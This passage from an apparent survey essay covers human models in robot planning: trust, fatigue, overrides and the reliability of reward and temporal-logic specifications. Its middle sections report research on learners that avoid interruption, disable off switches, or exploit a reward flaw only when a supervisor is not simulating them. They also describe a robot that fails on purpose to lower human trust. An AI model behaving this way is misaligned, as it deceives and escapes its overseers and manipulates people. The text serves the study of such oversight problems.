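If p is 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload, and workload varies independently between attempts, a rested operator succeeds 85% of the time and needs 1.18 attempts per waypoint on average. With f = 0.7, a tired operator succeeds 59.5% of the time and needs 1.68 attempts. A circle takes 10 time units, so fatigue adds about 5 time units per waypoint, while a flight between neighbouring points takes 60. This helps to explain why fatigue affected the results less than skill did, and why the operator's choice of roads had the largest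 effect.

The best plan depends on the drone's operator. For a mission to three waypoints, the plan for an operator who always avoids restricted zones uses 8 units of fuel, while the plan for one willing to fly through them uses 5. Feng and colleagues can also calculate the trade-off between mission time and restricted-zone entries for a given operator. In one case, the mission takes about 400 time units with an average of 0.75 entries, or at least 1,040 time units with none.

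The paper has no data on real operators, so its operator model uses invented numbers that follow general trends in research on human performance. In one study it cites, people's response rates in a monitoring task began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70–80% of the initial rate. The experiments show what a planner can do with an operator model, but they don't test whether this one is accurate.

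### Trust as a hidden state

A program can count tasks, but it can't observe trust directly. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, treat trust as a hidden part of the state, a number θ from 1 to 7 that the robot infers from what the person does. In their task, a robot arm clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and pick up the object. The rewards are:

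| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One part of the model describes how trust changes. After an outcome e, the new trust level follows a normal distribution around α_e · θ + β_e, with α and β estimated from data for each outcome. The other part describes what people do. A person with trust θ believes that the robot will succeed with probability q = S(γθ + η), where γ and η depend on the object and S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The person lets the robot continue with probability

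S(q · r_success + (1 − q) · r_failure).

If q is 0.7, the person lets the robot take a bottle with probability S(0.7) = 0.67 but the glass with probability S(−0.6) = 0.35. If q is 0.9, the probabilities rise to 0.71 for a bottle and 0.86 for the glass. Trust matters much more for the glass, so a robot that always succeeds can earn more by starting with the bottles.

Chen and colleagues fitted the trust model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online. It fitted their choices slightly better than a model without trust (log-likelihood −153.4 compared with −156.4), but it has about twice as many parameters.

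They then compared a robot that used the trust model with one that assumed a fixed human policy. The trust-aware robot took the bottles first and the glass last, while the other started with the glass. Both robots always succeeded, so every intervention reduced the reward. Teams with the trust-aware robot earned significantly more reward, both among 201 people online (p = 0.006) and among 20 in the laboratory (p = 0.004). People working with it stepped in to take the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in the laboratory. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups.

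These studies show that modelling trust can improve team performance. They don't show whether maximising trust does, because neither robot tried to. Chen and colleagues examined that question only in simulation. They assumed the robot would fail with the glass 90% of the time, so reaching for it would lose 7.8 in reward on average if nobody stepped in. They reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3 and let the robot fail on purpose. The policy with the highest expected reward reaches for the can first. If the simulated person does not step in, trust is probably high, so the robot deliberately fails with the bottles to lower trust before reaching for the glass. Over 10,000 runs, this policy averaged −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust.

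Maximising trust can make a team perform worse, at least in the model. The model assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who realised that the robot was dropping bottles on purpose would probably stop behaving as the model predicts.

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), the robot influences trust more openly, by asking for help. Most participants were more likely to intervene when their trust was low, particularly in complex tasks. The estimates suggest that asking for help in such tasks can increase trust. A policy that accounted for trust outperformed the best policy that ignored it.

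### Trust as a requirement

In these studies trust matters only because it affects the task, but Yu, Dong and colleagues make it part of the requirement in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023). Their self-driving car must visit three junctions in order without letting the driver's trust fall too low. When it reaches the last one, it must also assign a probability of at least 0.5 to trust being at level 6 or 7. Ordinary linear temporal logic can't refer to such probabilities, so they use an extension that can, distribution temporal logic. Their algorithm looks for the policy most likely to satisfy the requirement.

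The formula contains a mistake. As printed, it defines "low trust" as true only when the probability of the lowest trust level is greater than 1. That can't happen, so this part of the requirement rules nothing out.

Yu and colleagues based their model of drivers on an online study with 100 people and tested the policies on 21 others in a driving simulator. The calculated probability of meeting the requirements was 0.84 on one route and 0.73 on another. In the simulator, the requirements were met for 18 of the 21 drivers (0.86) on the first route and 17 (0.81) on the second. With only 21 drivers, the standard error is 0.08 to 0.10, so the model could still be quite far off. Across both routes, the reported success rate was 85% for the trust-aware policy and 77.5% for the shortest route, a difference of about three trips in 40.

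Drivers whose trust had been low for a long time struggled to regain it. The model can't represent this, because the next trust level depends only on the current one and the latest events. A designer could add the duration of low trust to the state, but each added variable multiplies the number of states. Seven levels of trust and three of fatigue would already increase the smallest wheelchair model from 2,304 states to 48,384.

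### When a person overrides the machine

Langlois and Everitt call an ordinary MDP combined with their override function a modified-action MDP. The function, P_A(a|π,s), gives the probability that action a actually happens in state s under the machine's policy π. Without overrides, P_A(a|π,s) equals π(a|s), and under the wheelchair's blending rule it is the joint policy.

Learning algorithms that find the same optimal policies in an ordinary MDP can find different ones in a modified-action MDP:

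| Learner | What it uses to judge an action | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | the total reward each whole policy earned | adapts to them |
| Q-learning | the reward, plus the value of the best next action | ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | the reward, plus the value of a next action drawn from its own policy | ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | the reward, plus the value of the next action that happened | adapts to later overrides, ignores one at the current step |

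Q-learning moves its estimate for action a in state s towards

r + γ · maxₐ' Q(s',a'),

where a is the action that happened. P_A does not appear in this formula. If an attendant stops the wheelchair, the learner updates its estimate for "stop" and leaves its estimate for "forward" unchanged. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values it would have found without overrides, provided that every action still happens infinitely often in every state. An attendant who always blocks an action would break this condition. Virtual Sarsa has a similar guarantee, provided its policy also settles on the actions it rates highest. Empirical Sarsa may have no stable solution at all.

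Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, had already studied learning agents that people interrupt. Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or bring boxes in from outside, which is more valuable and which the designer rewards more. When it rains, which is half of the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions as part of its task, it will tend to stay inside.

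They write the policy in force as

θ · I(s) · π_interrupt + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π,

where π_interrupt is what the robot does when a person interrupts it. I(s) specifies when an interruption should start, and θ limits the probability that the robot obeys. This has the same form as the blending rule, with θ · I(s) as the human's weight. A learner is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_interrupt, θ can approach 1 in such a way that the learner's own policy π still becomes optimal for the task without interruptions.

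A policy that maximises reward with the interruptions included does not generally have this property. In one example with a discount factor of 0.5, the best policy without interruptions earns 1 per step and scores 2, while an alternative earns 0.9 per step and scores 1.8. If interruptions remove the reward in one state at least half of the time, the first policy scores at most 1.75, so a learner that takes interruptions into account avoids that state permanently.

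Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the robot can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. Sarsa is not, but a simple change makes it so. Because the robot must keep trying every action, θ, the probability that it obeys an interruption, can't be 1 from the start. The schedule θ = 1 − c/log(t) works, where t is the step number and c is between 0 and 1. If c is 1, the robot still ignores about 14% of interruptions at step 1,000 and 7% at step one million. A 14% failure rate would be too high for a wheelchair's stop button. A smaller c makes the robot obey more often but gives it less chance to explore.

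A learner that adapts to overrides may also learn to deceive the person who oversees it. Langlois and Everitt tested this with a learner that chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. 10% of the time, it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either setting. Before any real task, a supervisor simulates the learner's policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner receives a reward of −3.

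Q-learning chose the real task and exploited the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor kept catching it, and its average reward was 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Evolution strategies found a policy that exploited the flaw in reality but not in the simulation, which earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average. A policy that exploits the flaw in neither setting earns 1.8. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's behaviour is preferable despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

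But a planner that ignores the wheelchair user's commands underestimates the risk of a crash, as in the first example with P_h. Langlois and Everitt found the same conflict in two grid worlds. In one, the learner could disable an off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which its moves were often random. Some learners left the switch alone and others avoided the whisky, but none did both.

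A designer can treat the two kinds of override differently. If the learner records the action it chose instead of the one executed, Q-learning treats the override as part of the environment and adapts to it. This would suit the wheelchair user's joystick, while the attendant's stop button could remain an action modification, which Q-learning ignores. The method fails if the person's decision to intervene depends on what the machine would do in other states, as it does for the supervisor who runs a simulation.

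Specifying the task in temporal logic doesn't remove the incentive to avoid oversight. Suppose an attendant watches one corridor and ends 15% of the wheelchair's trips there early. Of the remaining trips, 2% end in a crash, so the probability of safe arrival is 0.85 × 0.98 = 0.83. In an unwatched corridor, 10% of trips end in a crash and the rest arrive safely, so the probability is 0.90. Maximising the probability of ¬crash U target (reaching the target without crashing first) therefore selects the unwatched corridor, although its crash probability is about six times as high. Requiring a safe-arrival probability of at least 0.7 would allow either corridor, but adding a limit of 0.05 on the crash probability would rule out the unwatched one.

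### When it pays to let the person decide

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has given the robot the right reward. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead consider a robot that is unsure of the value U of its planned action, which the person knows. The robot can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

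A rational person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], while deciding alone is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worth less than deciding alone, and it is worth more whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore has an incentive to leave the off switch working.

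This result depends on the person being rational. Suppose U is 1 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and waiting is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) − 0.6 × e = 0.7 − 1.3e.

Waiting is better as long as e, the probability that the human makes a mistake, is below 0.46. If the robot is 95% sure that U is 1, acting is worth 0.85 and waiting is worth 0.95 − 1.05e, so waiting is better only if e is below about 0.095. If the robot is certain that U is 1, any chance of human error makes waiting worse. The robot's incentive to defer therefore also depends on its model of the human. A robot that overestimates how often people make mistakes, or is too confident about U, will stop deferring when it should still defer.

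### The cost of assuming less about the person

One remedy is to plan for a set of possible human policies, which Feng and colleagues call an admissible operating region. If an operator can choose among three roads, each way of dividing the probability among them is a point in a triangle. An ordinary MDP uses a single point, while a region covering the whole triangle allows any behaviour. A plan that works for a larger region is more robust but must be more cautious.

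In the example with ten critical cells, the cost of this caution is a loss of user control:

| Chance that the user steers at the obstacle | Chance of no collision at weight 0.1 | Weight that keeps this chance at 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.100 |
| at most 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.047 |
| anything up to 1 | 0.28 | 0.018 |

Allowing for a user who is twice as error-prone as expected halves the user's weight, and allowing for any behaviour cuts it by more than four fifths. Data can make the region smaller. Feng and colleagues suggest finding the corner of the region that most limits performance and collecting data on how operators behave there, since more precise estimates elsewhere may not improve the plan.

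Another approach treats the person as an opponent in a game and looks for a machine policy that succeeds whatever the person does. This needs no data about the person's habits. Feng and colleagues applied it to a drone mission to three waypoints and found an expected time of about 3,500 time units if the operator never lets the drone choose a road. When they modelled the operator with fixed probabilities, the expected time was between about 400 and 1,040, depending on how far the drone avoided restricted zones. Some missions might never end, because a hostile operator could send the drone round in circles. Feng and colleagues therefore added a fixed probability that the operator lets the drone choose, which is again an assumption about the operator.

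*Finite-Horizon Synthesis for Probabilistic Manipulation Domains*, by Wells, Kingston and colleagues, describes a robot arm that builds an arch from blocks that a person can also move. If the robot treats the person as an opponent, it builds the arch out of their reach, even if they would have helped. It also needs a limit on how many moves the person can make, because otherwise it may have no strategy that is sure to succeed. Wells and colleagues instead model the person as moving blocks with known probabilities. The robot can then build near the person and count on their help, without a limit on their moves, but this approach assumes the probabilities are given.

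A system can also keep estimating the human policy while it runs. How quickly it detects a change in the user's behaviour depends on the size of the change. If a user who used to steer at the obstacle 20% of the time starts doing so every time, three critical cells are enough to make the old estimate implausible, since it gives three such commands in a row a probability of only 0.2³ = 0.008. By then, however, the wheelchair has had a 31% chance of a collision, compared with 11% under the old behaviour. A change from 20% to 25% is less dangerous but could take hundreds of observations to detect, and a user may reach only a few critical cells on each trip.

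In *A Learning Based Optimal Human Robot Collaboration with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, Wu, Hu and Lin (2017) combine models of an assembly task, a robot, and a worker's trust and fatigue, and learn the unknown transition probabilities from samples. They guarantee that, with enough samples, the resulting policy is very likely to be almost as good as the best one for the true model. The number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the model. But the system must observe the worker's trust and fatigue perfectly in real time, and the transition probabilities must stay the same. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation and hope that advances in cognitive science will help.

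*Reachability-based Human-in-the-Loop Control with Uncertain Specifications* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues) combines a worst-case guarantee with online estimation. A remote driver wants to park a vehicle in one of two spaces, but the controller isn't told which. For each space, the controller calculates which steering inputs keep safe parking possible despite any disturbance within a known range. If the driver's input would make both spaces impossible to reach safely, the controller corrects it. Otherwise, the driver is free to choose. The controller estimates which space the driver wants and uses the estimate to guide corrections. A wrong estimate may send the vehicle to the wrong space, but it doesn't make the parking unsafe.

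The estimate itself is questionable. After each input, the controller rules out any space that the input does not fit. It then multiplies the probability of each remaining space by the size of the set of inputs that fit it, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the set has size 0.1 for the narrow space and 0.3 for the wide one, and the two spaces start out equally likely. If the driver's inputs fit both spaces, the probability of the wide space rises from 50% to 75% after one input and 90% after two, although the driver has shown no preference. Gao and colleagues argue that a driver is more likely to choose the easier space. That would justify giving the wide space a higher probability at the start, but not raising it again after every input.

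The safety guarantee holds only if parking is possible from the start under every disturbance in the known range. A parking lot with fixed obstacles can meet this condition, but a room with a randomly moving vacuum cleaner may not.

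## Do people make fewer mistakes writing rewards or writing formulas?

A wheelchair with a perfect model of its user can still behave badly if its engineer wrote down the wrong requirement. People often argue for temporal logic on the grounds that readers can see what a formula requires, while the consequences of a set of reward numbers are hard to see. To find the evidence for this argument, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that call temporal logic specifications interpretable. Three cited relevant social science, and none tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

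The other half of the argument, that people write bad rewards, has better support.

### Rewards that prefer a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on self-driving cars. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw:

- Does the reward pay for a way of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, and not just for results?
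- Does it rank two drives the opposite way from people?
- Does it accept too high a crash rate?
- Has the learner found a loophole, such as driving in circles to keep collecting rewards for progress?

The other four are warning signs: outcomes the reward leaves out, outcomes it counts twice, numbers the designer tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

At least 13 of the 19 rewards scored the way the car drove. One penalised changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both scores for nine of the rewards, and seven of the nine scored the crash higher.

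The third check looks for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked are equally good. Suppose a reward pays 10 per kilometre, subtracts 100 for a crash and gives a parked car 0. A successful trip of 10 kilometres scores 100, and a crash halfway scores 50 − 100 = −50. The two options are equally good when

100 · p − 50 · (1 − p) = 0,

so p is 1/3. At that rate there are two crashes for every successful trip, which makes 20 kilometres for two crashes. This reward therefore favours driving as soon as the car averages more than 10 kilometres per crash. To demand a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 100 to 10 million.

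None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. The strictest would still approve of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

A designer could reply that a realistic penalty would teach a car that still drives badly to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, but this requires the designer to state the true value. Of the ten publications they studied most closely, eight used rewards as hints for learning, and none of the eight explicitly separated the hints from the real objective.

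### Experts who rate situations

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people design rewards this way for up to an hour each. All 30 had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research, and 17 were PhD students.

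The task was to keep a simulated robot fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. The robot can eat only where the food is, and only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and then has to go to the water. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the robot isn't hungry and 0 otherwise expresses the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of participants added further rewards or penalties.

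Sixteen of the 30 final rewards (53%) were faulty, meaning that for at least one placement of the food and water, the best policy under the reward did worse at the task than it should have. Twenty-five rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were as far apart as possible.

Booth and colleagues attribute most of the faults to participants rating how good each situation was without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. With these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, which yields 0.3 per step, even though the numbers look sensible as ratings. If the food is nine steps away, the robot becomes thirsty on the way 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹), and then gets −1 per step until it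 is back at the water. By a rough calculation, a robot that keeps setting out for the food averages about 0 per step.

The 53% may overstate how badly experts understand rewards. Participants could win a bonus if an agent trained with their reward did well, so they had a reason to favour quick learning over an exact description of the task. But the task was tiny, and mistakes may be more common when people write rewards for a real vehicle, because they have to weigh many more outcomes.

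### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward that works in some layouts and fails in others still contains information about what its designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as an observation about the intended one and infers which intentions would have led someone to write it, given the environments the designer had in mind.

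Suppose an engineer tests a wheelchair only on flat floors and writes a reward that doesn't mention stairs. In a new building, a planner that takes the reward literally would go down a staircase because that is the shortest route. Under inverse reward design, the planner considers two possible engineers, one who thinks stairs are harmless and one who thinks they are a disaster. Because no test room had stairs, both could have written the same reward, so it is no evidence either way. If the planner gives a 10% probability to stairs carrying a penalty of 1,000, and taking the staircase adds 20 to the reward, the expected loss of 100 is larger than the gain. The vacuum cleaner was in every test room, so the written crash penalty is much better evidence about crashes.

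Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that planning cautiously in this way can reduce side effects of badly specified rewards. The wheelchair must still recognise stairs as new, and too much caution would keep it away from harmless new things such as a rug.

Later methods require more input from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people write a separate reward for each environment, and an algorithm combines these into a probability distribution over the intended reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that looks for environments where the current reward might fail and shows them to the designer. In tests with a simulated designer, this method did better than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty. In one case, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles.

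Designers have few other ways to check a reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from Knox and colleagues' checks, which are hard to apply by hand to complex traffic. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of runs. The measure can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

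### Misreading "until"

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people understand LTL after noticing a mistake in a roboticist's introduction to it, which nobody else in the audience seemed to spot. They used a first round with 90 students to collect good questions. In three further rounds, people translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas:

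| Participants | Wrong when translating into English | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students | 24% | 47% |

The students were taking a course in applied logic, and the researchers had all met LTL before.

About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 misread "until". By definition, φ U ψ holds at step t if ψ holds at some step j ≥ t and φ holds at every step from t up to, but not including, j. So ψ must eventually happen. Many people instead think that φ U ψ also holds if φ simply goes on forever. For the wheelchair's requirement, ¬crash U target, the two readings differ in one case:

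| Run | By definition | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the exit without a crash | satisfied | satisfied |
| Waits in a corner forever | violated | satisfied |
| Crashes before the exit | violated | violated |

That one case can reverse the machine's decision. Suppose the wheelchair reaches the exit with probability 0.9 if it sets off and crashes otherwise, while waiting never causes a crash. By definition, setting off satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and waiting with probability 0. Under the misreading, the probabilities are 0.9 and 1. An engineer who misreads the formula therefore expects the wheelchair to wait, but a planner that maximises the satisfaction probability makes it set off. The misreading is itself a legitimate requirement, called "weak until", which Hajnorouzi and colleagues used for their driver-support system.

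When people wrote formulas, their most common error was leaving out an "always". Another error involved events that should happen exactly once, like the visit to the petrol station. Fifteen students and two formal-methods researchers wrote the equivalent of F(p ∧ X G ¬p), which requires a last visit but allows any number of earlier ones. The correct formula begins with ¬p U, which rules those out.

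Published work has similar slips, such as Tumova and colleagues' ¬G epoxy and Fu and Topcu's GF ¬unsafe.

### Judging whether a formula is good enough

An engineer who reads a formula correctly still has to judge whether every run that satisfies it would be acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann tested people's ability to do this with signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a number, and its operators have time limits. If d is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres, G_[0,60] (d ≥ 0.5) requires the wheelchair to stay at least half a metre away from obstacles for the next 60 seconds.

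The study's 62 participants judged rules for a team of simulated robots playing capture the flag on a grid against robots that never moved. For each of 30 cases, they decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. If not, they chose between two reasons: no plan could obey the rules, or a plan that obeyed them could lose.

On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have got about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which is the error that matters most for safety.

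Siu and colleagues showed people the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Most preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so the symbols were not the only source of difficulty.

Training helps somewhat. People more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and the 13 most familiar participants were as confident when wrong as when right. In Greenman and colleagues' study, researchers made fewer errors than students, though the questions were not identical. Earlier research reviewed by Siu and colleagues found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method. The paper's subtitle, "for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work", suggests that this did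 not fully solve the problem.

Participants in these tests worked without the software that engineers normally use. A model checker could have found a losing plan if someone had first defined "losing" in a second formula. Greenman and colleagues point out that a tool will apply a formula as written, even if the person who wrote it misunderstands it. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs alongside the rules.

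### What the formula leaves open

A correct formula still depends on labels, which determine when propositions such as "crash" are true. In the wheelchair study, a crash means sharing a cell with the vacuum cleaner. On a real wheelchair, somebody has to decide whether brushing against a curtain counts, and whether the sensors can detect a collision with a low step. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, note that most work treats the labelling program as a black box, which invites errors and makes the formulas harder to interpret. They write the conditions into the formula itself. "At the object", for example, becomes

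(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r²,

where (x, y) is the robot's position, (x₀, y₀) the object's, and r the permitted distance. The designer still has to choose r, but a reader can now see it. Rewards need labels too, since a crash penalty applies only when the program detects a crash.

The logic doesn't determine the threshold β, so people have to choose that too. Knox and colleagues' third check also works for thresholds. Suppose that β = 0.7, trips are 10 kilometres long, and every failure is a crash halfway. There are then seven successful trips for every three crashes, or about 28 kilometres per crash. That is hardly better than the 10 kilometres per crash allowed by the reward in the earlier example. A million kilometres per crash would require a β of about 0.99999. A threshold has the advantage that anyone can read the permitted failure rate directly from it, while a crash penalty first has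 to be compared with all the other rewards.

Formulas also don't rank the runs that satisfy them. A smooth trip of 20 seconds and a jerky one of five minutes both satisfy ¬crash U target. The designer can add a time limit, such as one minute, but trips of 10 and 59 seconds may still count as equally good. STL offers a finer score called robustness. For the half-metre rule, it is the smallest value of d − 0.5 during the minute, so a wheelchair whose closest distance is 0.9 metres scores 0.4. This score rewards extra distance even if the user doesn't care about it. Someone who also wants comfort and speed has to weigh them against each other, as a reward designer does.

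### Help with writing specifications

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which makes a formula more precise when a system fails to learn from it. AutoSpec splits the task into stages, each of which requires reaching one region while avoiding others. If the learned policy for a stage succeeds less often than a threshold set by the user, AutoSpec tries four changes in turn:

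1. It shrinks the target region or enlarges the region to avoid, based on where sampled runs went.
2. It adds a waypoint.
3. It removes starting points from which runs failed.
4. It looks for another route through the stages.

In one example, the robot has to pass through a middle region on its way to the goal, but part of that region is a trap that it can't leave. AutoSpec removes the trap from the region.

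Every run that satisfies the refined formula also satisfies the original, so AutoSpec can't weaken a requirement, but it also can't restore good runs that the author ruled out by mistake. Bad runs that the author allowed don't prompt a refinement either. If someone writes F(p ∧ X G ¬p) for "exactly one visit", a policy that makes three visits satisfies the formula, which gives AutoSpec no failure to correct.

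A second approach combines formulas and rewards. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) use STL formulas to detect events, such as staying too close to another car for several seconds. A reward machine then sets the rewards according to these events. The designer can run several machines at once and take a weighted sum of their rewards. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues argue that this makes it easier to trace why the system received a reward. Their three case studies are simulated environments, so they don't show whether people make fewer mistakes this way. The designer also has to choose the weights, in addition to the formulas.

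Language models can also write the formula from an ordinary instruction. *ReasonSTL* (2026) describes a model that learns to translate into STL with the help of tools and rewards for intermediate steps, and *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) uses feedback to improve the translation. Suppose the instruction is "if the vacuum cleaner comes close, stop soon". One translation is

G_[0,∞) (d < 1 → F_[0,2] stopped),

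which sets "close" to one metre and "soon" to two seconds. The speaker may have had neither number in mind. English is ambiguous in other ways too. Some of Greenman and colleagues' students took "the blue light will turn on" to mean that the light must first be off, and others didn't. *ReasonSTL* includes separate symbols for a quantity crossing a threshold, which can express the difference once the translator knows what the speaker meant.

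A translator writes the formulas, which is the task people do worst, so people only have to check them. In Greenman and colleagues' study, people made about half as many errors when reading formulas as when writing them. But someone who has to approve a formula is in much the same position as the participants in Siu and colleagues' study, who tended to accept specifications that allowed a loss.

### The same people and the same task

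The error rates, 53% for rewards and 47% for formulas, don't show that the two are about equally hard to write, because the tasks differed. Booth and colleagues' participants spent up to an hour on a reward that had to work in 12 layouts, whereas Greenman and colleagues' students translated single sentences into formulas.

The closest study to a direct comparison is *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), which compared rewards with planning goals. A planning goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is in room B", and is much simpler than a temporal logic formula. Fifteen people recruited online watched videos of a robot or self-driving car doing three tasks, and wrote a goal and a reward for each task. They wrote the rewards by filling in a table of scores for taking an action while some fact was true.

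People wrote correct rewards more often than correct goals (47% compared with 18%). Many wrong goals included facts that were true only halfway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". When Rani and colleagues repeated the study with five people and videos that showed when facts became false, the figures were 67% for rewards and 73% for goals. In a third version, where people scored facts without actions, both figures were 67%. When another 15 people had to pick the video that matched a given specification, they were right 91% of the time for rewards and 93% for goals.

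Participants still strongly preferred goals to rewards. Rewards took about 80% longer to write, and participants rated writing them as more demanding. Preference was therefore a poor guide to accuracy, as it was for the English text in Siu and colleagues' study.

No published study seems to have asked the same people to write both a reward and a temporal logic formula for the same task. The suitcase mistake suggests that either one could lead to fewer mistakes. A planning goal can't express "pick up the suitcase and later put it down in room B", but LTL can, with F(holding ∧ F delivered). Some participants might have done better with LTL, and others might have put the operators in the wrong place. Rani and colleagues' tasks also involved no chance, so nobody had to choose a crash penalty or a threshold β.
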